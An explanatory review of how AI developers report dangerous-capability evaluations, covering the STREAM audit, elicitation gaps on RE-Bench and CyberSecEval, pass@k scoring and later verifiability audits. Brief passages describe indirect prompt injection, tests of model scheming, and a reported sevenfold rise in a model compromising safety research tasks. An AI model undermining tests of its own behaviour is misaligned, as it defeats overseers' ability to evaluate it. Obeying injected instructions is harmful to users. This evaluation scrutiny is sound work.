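The Claude 4 card shows how much these details matter. Claude Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 ± 0.08 on a set of "creative biology" questions. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the mean because someone misusing the model would have no way to tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is sensible, and readers can judge it because Anthropic gave both scores. However, Anthropic did not explain beside the score what ± 0.08 measures. If it is a 95% interval, the range is 0.37 to 0.53.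 If it is a standard error, the 95% range is about 0.29 to 0.61. Anthropic treated an earlier model's similar score, 0.41 ± 0.1, as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. How weak that evidence is depends partly on what the ± figures measure.

STREAM covers exclusions least well. It has items on leaving out some of a test's questions, but none on discarding runs or leaving a whole test out of the card. Some items apply only if the developer did something unusual, such as changing a benchmark's standard method. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell when such an item applies, so a developer that makes a change without reporting it may lose no credit.

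### How the audit worked

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three 2025 cards against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3 (16 April), Anthropic's for Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). Google had first published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the audit used one published ten weeks later. All three cards predate STREAM, so the audit could not measure whether the companies were following it.

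The selection favoured companies that reported their tests well. Reed and colleagues considered only public cards for frontier models, from companies that had pledged to test for chemical and biological risks, and only cards with enough detail about those tests to compare with the checklist. They chose three cards, each from a different company. Some other companies had published no card for their main model or had written too little to assess. The results are therefore better than a typical card from that spring would have produced.

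For most tests, two analysts applied the checklist independently. They noted the passages that supported each judgement, rated the item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote a short reason. All three authors then met and settled differences, usually by consensus but in a few cases by majority vote. They ran short of time on the Gemini card, so only one analyst did the first assessment, although all three discussed it in detail afterwards. The lack of a second independent assessment matters more here because Gemini got the lowest counts.

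Reed and colleagues then sent each company's safety team a summary of the ratings with the reasons, invited objections, and considered them before finalising the ratings. On 28 October 2025 they attached a spreadsheet to the paper as the appendix for the detailed ratings and any disagreements. The paper itself does not report how many ratings the companies disputed or how many changed as a result. It also does not report how often the two analysts agreed, which STREAM requires developers to report when people grade a test.

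All three auditors had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each item meant, but their ratings are not evidence of whether people new to the checklist would reach the same results. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings or with the choice of items. Company review gives some protection against overly harsh ratings but less against overly generous ones, which a company has little reason to object to.

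The audit covers only question sets on chemical and biological risks. It leaves out uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Either can matter more to a safety decision than a question set. For example, the audit does not assess how well Anthropic reported its controlled trial of whether Claude 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons.

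### What the three cards contained

Across all three cards, 16 of 23 items were at least partly satisfied for some test, including 8 that were fully satisfied. No test satisfied the remaining 7, even partly. Reed and colleagues call this combined result "Best Current Practice" because it takes the highest rating that any test achieved on each item. No single test came close to satisfying 16 items.

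| Card | Test | Items at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 (Opus 4) | Subset of LAB-Bench, on biology research skills (its best result) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (its best results) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Developers could close much of the gap between 16 and 11 by adopting each other's reporting practices. All three cards reported a version of SecureBio's virology test, for example. Google labelled its confidence intervals but left out the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic included expert scores but no labelled intervals. Reporting these details would reveal no secrets, and a developer can copy the published expert scores from the benchmark's paper in a minute.

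Reed and colleagues added the missing expert scores to Google's chart of six results. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. The revised chart is much more worrying, because it shows Gemini beating the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, Reed and colleagues note in the caption that the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes the model look better.

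### Why the checklist has 28 items and the summary counts 23

Reed and colleagues do not explain the change from 28 to 23, but the structure of the checklist accounts for it. Some sets of items are alternatives to each other. Three items about human graders apply if people graded the answers, and three about automated grading apply if a model did. Similarly, three items apply to tests with a human comparison score and two to tests without one. Counting only one set from each pair, the longer one where they differ, gives 28 − 3 − 2 = 23.

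This also explains why the number of applicable items varies. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, so the three grading items do not apply and 20 remain. If it also has no human comparison, 19 remain, which matches Gemini's total. An open-ended test without a human comparison has 22 applicable items, which matches the total for o3's long-form questions.

The other two totals do not fit. ProtocolQA was open-ended in the o3 card, so it should have had 22 or 23 applicable items, but the paper gives 20. The LAB-Bench tests in the Claude 4 card were multiple-choice and came with human scores, so they should have had 20, but the paper gives 23. Reed and colleagues may have swapped the two totals. If so, Anthropic's best result would be 11 of 20 and OpenAI's 11 of 23, which reverses their order. This evidence is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two companies. The discrepancy does not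 affect Gemini's lower count.

The counts also don't show which tests were most worth running. ProtocolQA was the better documented of the two o3 tests in the table, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, considers the virology test more relevant because it targets practical know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. Epoch AI points out that ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols. Real laboratory mistakes may look different, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

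### What no card contained

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven items that no card met: example questions, elicitation details, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The lack of example questions matters most for private tests, since readers cannot look those up. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons written by staff at the consulting firm Deloitte. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, below the threshold of 27. Reed and colleagues object that readers cannot tell whether the questions call for recalling facts or for planning and reasoning, and a low score means something different in each case. Publishing one example with the pathogen's name blacked out would carry little risk of releasing dangerous material or of the questions ending up in training data, the two things developers may worry about.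 OpenAI had published redacted questions like this in 2024.

The same test shows why STREAM has items on graders. Outside experts marked the answers by hand, and Anthropic warned that this made the results unreliable, but it did not report how often the graders agreed. An earlier Claude model had scored 18 out of 33, so readers cannot tell whether the new model's 17 reflects a small decline or a difference in grading. Still, 17 was far enough below 27 that moderate disagreement among the graders would not have changed the result.

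All three developers gave some information about elicitation, but none met the minimum. Anthropic, for instance, reported that it used "10-shot" prompting on the virology test, which means showing the model ten worked examples first. It also reported that Opus 4 had no search or bioinformatics tools for the LAB-Bench tests. The lack of tools matters because Anthropic's threshold was for a "well-elicited" model to match humans on all four LAB-Bench tasks, and Opus 4 did so on three. It fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. Tools might not have helped with figures, but the card reports no run with tools to check this.

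Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because they are commercially valuable, because they could help attackers, or because nobody thought to include them. The audit cannot show which of these explanations is right. A checklist would be enough to fix an oversight, but a company with a real secret would need an outsider to check and vouch for the work.

The third gap is in what STREAM calls falsification, which means stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for most of its individual tests. Opus 4 passed the threshold on the virology test and missed it on the Deloitte questions and LAB-Bench. But Anthropic published no rule for combining such results, so readers cannot tell how many thresholds the model would have had to pass before Anthropic assigned it to a higher risk level. OpenAI sets indicative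 thresholds in advance, but the auditors found no card that stated clearly enough what would have changed the developer's conclusion. They ask developers to publish a provisional list of worrying results before testing, which developers could still revise with an explanation. They do not want a rigid formula, and accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole.

### One virology test, two formats

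The audit's best example of a test condition changing a finding comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which SecureBio asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology than o1.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to select every correct answer and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested the same two models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement of nine percentage points that was not visible in OpenAI's results. Human experts averaged 22.1%.

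| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's test) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Select all correct answers (SecureBio's test) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

A stricter format can magnify a small difference in accuracy. Suppose every question has five statements, and the model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81% of statements gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81^5), while one that is right about 85% does so 44% of the time (0.85^5). A gap of four points per statement becomes nine points per question. The stricter format also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but random true-or-false guesses get all five statements right only about 3% of the time. Real questions differ from this example because their statements are related, and a model that misunderstands the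 experiment may get several wrong at once.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may already have been saturated. A ceiling of 59% is possible, since scores on some other biology benchmarks have levelled off well below 100%, apparently in part because of errors in the questions or answers.

The format was not the only difference between the tests, however. OpenAI had used an early variant with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests, so the prompts and other settings may also have differed. The format is still the most likely explanation for the difference in difficulty, because that difference is large and the questions changed only slightly.

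OpenAI stated in its card that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of concealment. But OpenAI did not explain how the choice might affect the result, and few readers would have guessed that it could hide an improvement. OpenAI did this better for ProtocolQA, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

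The example also does not show that OpenAI reached the wrong decision about o3. The company concluded that the model was below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, and the virology test was only one part of the evidence. On SecureBio's figures, o1 had already beaten the human experts, so both models would have exceeded a threshold set at expert level. The harder format mainly showed how quickly the models were improving, which matters for predicting when a later model will cross a threshold.

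Anthropic named the harder format in its Claude 4 card, a month after OpenAI's o3 card. OpenAI has since named the format too, listing the test as "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting" in its card for the biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### Since the audit

Reed and colleagues called for others to repeat their audit on newer cards. As of December 2026, neither a repeat nor a second version of STREAM seems to have appeared. The nearest successor is the *Evaluation Cards* project, in which Reuel and colleagues compare their own format with STREAM and several others. They chose a permissive standard instead of a prescriptive checklist, and their audit covers public test results in general, so it cannot show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind now meets more of the STREAM items than in spring 2025.

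## What do the cards say about scaffolds, tools and attempts?

The STREAM audit covered fixed sets of questions, most of which a model can answer from a prompt alone. In tests of hacking and AI research, the model usually works as an agent with tools and may run for hours, so its score depends more on the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget. Developers reported these conditions unevenly in 2025. In one card, Google gave the number of runs for some agent tests but not others. Anthropic gave the number of runs for several tests but did not state a time or token limit. Three disputed results from that period show how much the missing details can matter.

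### Stein-Perlman's reading of the 2025 cards

The critic Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices on his blog, AI Lab Watch, publicised all three. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, a month before the review, he had opened a trial version of a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine the companies' tests.

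His main complaint was that the companies did not explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. But its deep research agent had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what share would have been enough. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no score. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

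He also found that Anthropic had reversed its position on LAB-Bench, a biology test. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic called the test saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out a dangerous capability. In the Claude 4 card, three months later, it again compared a model with the test's threshold and did not mention its earlier judgement.

His other complaint was weak elicitation. Companies sometimes withheld important tools, or recorded a failure when the model gave up early or formatted its answer wrongly, although a real user could fix such problems. Stein-Perlman concluded that the models were substantially more capable than reported, and in some cases massively so. He offered three main examples:

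- Anthropic reported 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of a test of AI research, while METR had obtained 0.51 from an older model.
- Google DeepMind's score on the same test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result.
- Other researchers raised a score on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman called his examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked", because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples can therefore show that a developer's score was sometimes much too low, but not how often. Judging from the original documents, much or all of the gap in the first two examples may come from how the testers combined their runs, and the third did not involve a Meta model.

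### Anthropic's 0.24 and METR's 0.51

The first two examples both use RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution written by an expert.

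Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks and reported an average score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman says the previous model, widely known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in METR's. On these figures, the difference between testers (0.30) was much larger than the difference between models (0.03). He inferred that Anthropic's elicitation was much worse than METR's.

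Another possible explanation is that Wijk and colleagues reported the best score from k runs, while Anthropic reported an average. Wijk and colleagues also found that most of the agents' solutions scored close to 0, with an occasional very good one. When results are this uneven, the best of several runs is far above the average.

To illustrate the effect, suppose that each run scores either 0 or 1, and that 21% of runs score 1. The average is 0.21, but the expected best of three runs is 1 − 0.79^3, or 0.51. A gap of this size could therefore arise without any difference in elicitation. The calculation does not explain the actual gap, because real RE-Bench scores can fall between 0 and 1 or exceed 1, and Stein-Perlman does not give the number of runs behind METR's 0.51. In May he had acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it.

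Stein-Perlman criticizes Anthropic's disclosure more strongly. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because their infrastructure differed, and said it aimed to reduce the differences, but it did not describe them or give the time limit. It did report the number of runs, which he thought oddly small (only four on one task). Its chart covers only "non-failing trials", and it did not state whether the average also excludes failures. Without these details, readers cannot judge how much of the gap between the scores came from elicitation.

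On this benchmark, the time limit matters as much as the number of runs. When Wijk and colleagues gave human experts and agents two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. A developer could truthfully report that either group beat the other, depending on how much time it allowed.

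### How Google's 0.15 became 0.73

The second example involves two scores for the same Google model on the same tasks. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an average RE-Bench score of 0.73, close to Stein-Perlman's 0.72. Google noted that it had corrected the figure by recalculating it with METR's method. The card still gives the model's average as roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which fits the old score of about 0.15.

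Both figures can be right, because the lower one describes a typical run and the higher one describes the best of many. But Google had corrected the score without revising the argument based on it. The same card still described the model as "far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench, and ruled out a large acceleration of AI research because of its "poor median performance". A score of 0.73 does not obviously support either statement, and the card did not give the number of runs, which would have helped readers reconcile the score with them.

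Google gave a much fuller account in June. It used METR's scaffold with minimal changes and allowed 32 hours per task, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It made more runs than that, 64 of the shorter and 24 of the longer, and repeatedly drew samples of 43 or 16 from them. It took the best score in each sample and used the spread of those scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval.

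Google made an exception for one task and averaged the runs instead of taking the best one, because the agent cannot see its score while working and so could not have known which run to submit. It ran only five of the seven tasks because the other two need internet access, which it does not allow for security reasons. Google reported these choices, so readers can judge them.

On this basis, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Google still concluded that the model was below its alert threshold. It said it had set the threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so AI systems should match humans on them early. This argument is reasonable and more persuasive than the one in May because it does not depend on describing the model as weak. However, Google did not state whether it had set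 the threshold before seeing the higher scores.

### The hacking test that went from 5% to 100%

Stein-Perlman's third example involves CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in 2024. It includes small programs with a memory flaw that the model has to exploit. Every model Meta tested scored low, and Meta concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

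Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two parts of Meta's benchmark. On the part about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% in Meta's test and 100% in the rerun. This shows that Meta's test set-up was weak, but not that Meta understated the abilities of its own models.

In Meta's version, the model received the whole source file and had to reply with only the input that would exploit the flaw. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program. Glazunov and Brand's system, called Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and let it take up to 16 steps per attempt. A separate component automatically checked whether the exploit worked. Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's version with extra attempts, so readers can separate the effect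 of more attempts from that of the new set-up.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

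For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from reasoning, tools and repeated steps. These raised its score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt raised it only to 0.20. The extra attempts produced only partial solutions, worth half a point each, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from that approach to level off at around 0.50 no matter how many attempts the model made.

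The weaker models gained much less, partly because the prompt did not mention that they had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, which a real attacker would already know, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Other conditions changed the results on the second part of the benchmark, in which the model has to crash a program:

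- **Scoring:** A more reliable crash detector doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt and one attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32.
- **Budget:** Doubling the limit from 16 to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 attempts from 0.60 to 0.76.
- **Faulty tasks:** Some of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

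A higher score is not always more accurate. On the faulty tasks, better elicitation helped the models find a shortcut as well as solve the intended problem.

Glazunov and Brand did not think their results showed a dangerous capability. They had tested models on small, isolated programs that always contained a flaw, and thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' work. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model was not dangerous, but argues that Meta's low scores could not have shown this, since a capable model would also have scored badly. Meta later listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation of CyberSecEval 3, but kept the same method.

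The same mistake would have worse consequences now. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find complex vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks. A test that allowed such a model only one unassisted answer could miss this capability.

### Why 12 attempts cannot be compared with one

Suppose one developer reports that its model solved half of a set of hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each, and another reports that its model solved 30% of the same challenges with one attempt at each. The first model has the higher score but could easily be the weaker one, because a model that solves 50% of the challenges within 12 attempts (pass@12) might solve anywhere from about 6% to 50% of them with a single attempt (pass@1).

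In the Naptime results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.96 with ten attempts and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one. A reader who had only those two figures would wrongly conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro was better, when GPT-4 Turbo did better whenever both had the same number of attempts. Even when two models get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on what that number is. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Gemini 1.5 Flash with one attempt, 0.04 to 0.01, but lost with 20, 0.21 to 0.26.

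Such a comparison can also penalise the more careful developer, because allowing 12 attempts in a test for a dangerous capability is more cautious but makes the model look more dangerous. A developer that has run 12 attempts at each challenge can calculate the single-attempt score from the same data, so it could publish both scores with almost no extra work.

Readers also need to know how the developer turned attempts into a score. In its Gemini card, Google's own scores on ordinary capability benchmarks generally come from single attempts, and it averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce noise. Some of the scores it quotes for xAI's Grok models use a majority vote among 64 answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Google's scaffold produced several attempted solutions and the model chose between them. Unlike averaging, majority voting and self-selection can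 raise the expected score, and an ordinary user could use either method. Counting a success if any attempt works usually raises the score most, but it is realistic only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

That distinction applies to another of Stein-Perlman's claims, that Anthropic gave its models only one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 times on 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and reported an average of 9.65 problems solved, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. The model therefore had many attempts, but it did not get full credit for a problem it solved only occasionally.

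Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers can probably improve a 10% success rate easily. If the model was equally likely to solve each of the 42 problems, its pass@10 would be about 93%. If it always solved the same few problems and never the others, its pass@10 would stay at 23%. The card gives no results for individual problems, so readers cannot tell whether the model would have crossed the 50% threshold if Anthropic had counted successes this way.

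The card contains enough data to do the calculation for one other task, in which the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Of its 30 trials, 4 (13%) were good enough to count, which is below Anthropic's threshold of 20%. The standard estimate of pass@10 from these results is 1 − C(26, 10)/C(30, 10), or 82%, so the model would probably have passed the task under the rule Anthropic had planned earlier.

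Neither rule is clearly right. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the work of an entry-level engineer "reliably", and an average measures reliability better. The earlier rule is more useful as a warning of what a slightly better model or scaffold could soon do.

### What two developers disclosed about their agent tests

The table shows the conditions that Anthropic and Google disclosed for particular agent tests in 2025. The Anthropic rows come from the autonomy section of the Claude 3.7 card.

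| Test | Scaffold | Tools | Runs or attempts | Time or token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, hard software bugs | Not named | "Various tools" | 20, averaged | Not given |
| Claude 3.7, removing duplicates | Not named | "Various tools" | 30 trials | Not given |
| Claude 3.7, RE-Bench | Not named | "Various tools" | Reported; only 4 on one task | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking (May) | Not named | No internet in one suite; others not listed | Not given | Not given |
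| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RE-Bench (May) | Not named | No internet; others not listed | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stealth and situational awareness (May) | Not named | Not listed | 50 trials | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RE-Bench (June) | METR's, slightly adjusted | No internet; others not listed | 43 or 16 runs, best score counted | 32 hours in total |

Anthropic described its elicitation in general terms. It refined its prompts by studying failures, showed the model how to use its tools, and tried techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. This suggests real effort, but readers cannot tell which of these it used in each test, or how much they helped.

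The hacking row matters most because hacking was the only area where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one of Google's alert thresholds. The model solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on the company's new benchmark. If it had only one attempt at each, better elicitation might well have raised that number, but if it had ten or more, the 4 already includes challenges that it solves only occasionally. Stein-Perlman had heard that Google used at least ten attempts, but readers of the card should not have to rely on hearsay for this. Google did state the attempt rule for its ordinary capability benchmarks in the same card, so it evidently considered that information fit to publish.

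Google also acknowledged in a footnote that the older Gemini 1.5 Pro had improved significantly since Google first published its hacking results, probably partly because of better scaffolding, along with further training. Google did not separate the two effects, so readers can't tell from the chart how much of the later models' progress came from the models themselves.

A developer can report the number of trials and still leave the scoring rule unclear. Google gave the model 50 trials at each of 11 challenges in situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. The model failed every trial on eight challenges and succeeded at least once on the other three, but Google's summary table counts only two as solved. Google must have required more than one success in 50, but the card doesn't define "solves".

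In June, Google added that the scaffolds for these tests prompted the model to reason step by step and reflect on its work. It also summarised tests by outside groups, mostly in words. One group compared the model's ability to scheme with that of other models, and another tested its hacking skills in simulated company networks. The summary gives no scores, scaffolds or numbers of attempts for either group. Outside testing can be a good check on elicitation, but readers can't tell from this summary whether the outside groups drew more capability out of the model than Google did.

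The same gap affects tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Outside testers looked for weaknesses in how Gemini calls functions and for areas where attacks worked more often, but Google's summary of their work does not list the attacks, the number of tries or the success rates. The number of tries matters because attackers can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, 100 tries give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

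### Replies and later cards

None of the commenters under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* spoke for a company. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a model can do well on current tests and still be much less useful in practice than its scores suggest, because the tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning. If so, weak elicitation matters less, because even a well-elicited score would be poor evidence of real ability. But a developer that takes this view also should not treat a low score as strong evidence of safety.

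Another commenter claimed to be disclosing previously unknown software vulnerabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 had found, and blamed the low hacking scores on testers' lack of skill. The comment includes no details that would let a reader check this. A commenter on another forum doubted that companies would ever volunteer unfavourable results, but thought outsiders could catch some omissions by testing the public models.

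In August 2025, Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had come to accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Once a company assumes that the capability exists, its case for safety depends on whether its safeguards work, and a score that underestimates the model no longer supports that case. Elicitation still matters wherever a company uses a low score to rule a capability out.

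Outsiders could question Anthropic's RE-Bench result only because METR had published the benchmark and its own scores. Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no section on RE-Bench among its AI research tests. It lists the hard SWE-bench problems and six tasks from an internal suite, including writing a compiler and training a language model. Outsiders can't rerun a private task to see whether a better scaffold would raise the score, so they depend more on what the developer discloses about the test conditions.

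Moving on from RE-Bench was reasonable because the best models had little room left to improve on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's run logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.97 and Opus 4.5 a score of 0.62. These scores count each run as a success or a failure, so they are not on the same scale as Anthropic's 0.24 or Google's 0.73.

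## Can an outsider tell what was left out and verify the claims?

Outsiders usually can't tell what was left out or verify the claims. Most of the claims examined in one 2026 audit lacked something a reader would need to check them, and readers can rarely tell from a card whether its developer discarded a run or withheld a whole test. In the case of Claude Fable 5, a second model answered some of the requests sent to it, so even testers with full access to the product had to work out which model's answers they were scoring.

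### How many claims can a reader check?

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examines whether readers can validate developers' claims about performance, safety and reliability using only the information released alongside them. The audit, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six fields to judge whether someone else could reproduce each claim. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed.

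All three problems affect a claim in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic tested whether the model helps people plan attacks with novel chemical agents. Seven chemists with PhDs had the model's help, and three had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that the model gave "significant uplift over the non-expert control group". "Significant" could mean large or unlikely to be due to chance. The card gives the group sizes and states that outside experts graded the work, but its section on chemical results gives no numerical score for either group. The participants used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, which outsiders cannot obtain.

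The group sizes allow a partial check. If the model made no difference, the three unassisted chemists would be equally likely to take any three of the ten places in a ranking. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possibilities, so they would take the bottom three places with a probability of 1 in 120, or 0.8%. Even a trial this small could therefore have produced strong evidence, but readers would need the ten individual scores, which were not published, to tell whether it did. If the unassisted chemist did better in just three of the 21 possible pairings of an assisted chemist with an unassisted one, the probability of a result at least that favorable to the assisted group would be 7 in 120, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

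Other claims are easy to check. Anthropic said it had set Fable to pass most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Anyone with an account could have tested this by sending Fable questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI sent Fable questions on biology and cybersecurity, and the model refused nearly all of them.

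The share of verifiable claims therefore depends heavily on which claims an auditor picks. Chaudhury's 61 claims average fewer than four per document, while a long system card contains hundreds. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval around 21% would run from about 13% to 33%. The audit, which Chaudhury calls a proof of concept, is better evidence of why claims fail than of how many fail. Chaudhury may also have a commercial interest in outside testing, since the chief executive of LayerLens, an AI evaluation company, has the same name.

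Scoring involves judgement too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a similar small audit. The auditors scored one paper's account of its scaffold as "partial" but found the case for "absent" strong. They think a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second scorer. They also found that, for two of the twelve benchmarks, the code repository held more of the relevant detail than the paper did, so what a reader finds depends on which one they consult.

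Mahule's larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. The first figure is higher than Chaudhury's 21%, but the two are compatible because a claim can have good support without giving readers enough detail to reproduce it. Many models on Hugging Face are also free to download, so access is less of an obstacle. The more relevant result for system cards is that safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

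### One card, read closely

These audits took a few claims from each of many documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, instead concentrated on one card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula assessed the reporting and did not test the models.

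It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public version of the model does not offer. Better disclosure would solve only part of this. Anthropic could publish its test software, but even if it described its computing budget precisely, a university that could not afford the same computing still could not reproduce the results that depend on it.

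Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers get into the model's training data. Contamination raises scores on tests of ability, so a test for a dangerous capability may exaggerate the danger. If a test of behaviour is contaminated, the model may have learned which answers the testers want and look safer than it is.

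Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Both findings can be true if Anthropic used to disclose much more than its competitors and still discloses somewhat more. A reader with only the new card would not have noticed the change.

The analysis is most critical of how the card presents results that got worse. Simula calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model more favourably than the evidence supports. It cites three declines, all of which Anthropic reported somewhere in the card:

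- The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour.
- The model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.
- The model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

The criticism fits the first decline best. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's, and does not mention the sevenfold increase. A ratio can exaggerate a problem, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would also be sevenfold, but someone who read only the summary would not know to ask about the increase.

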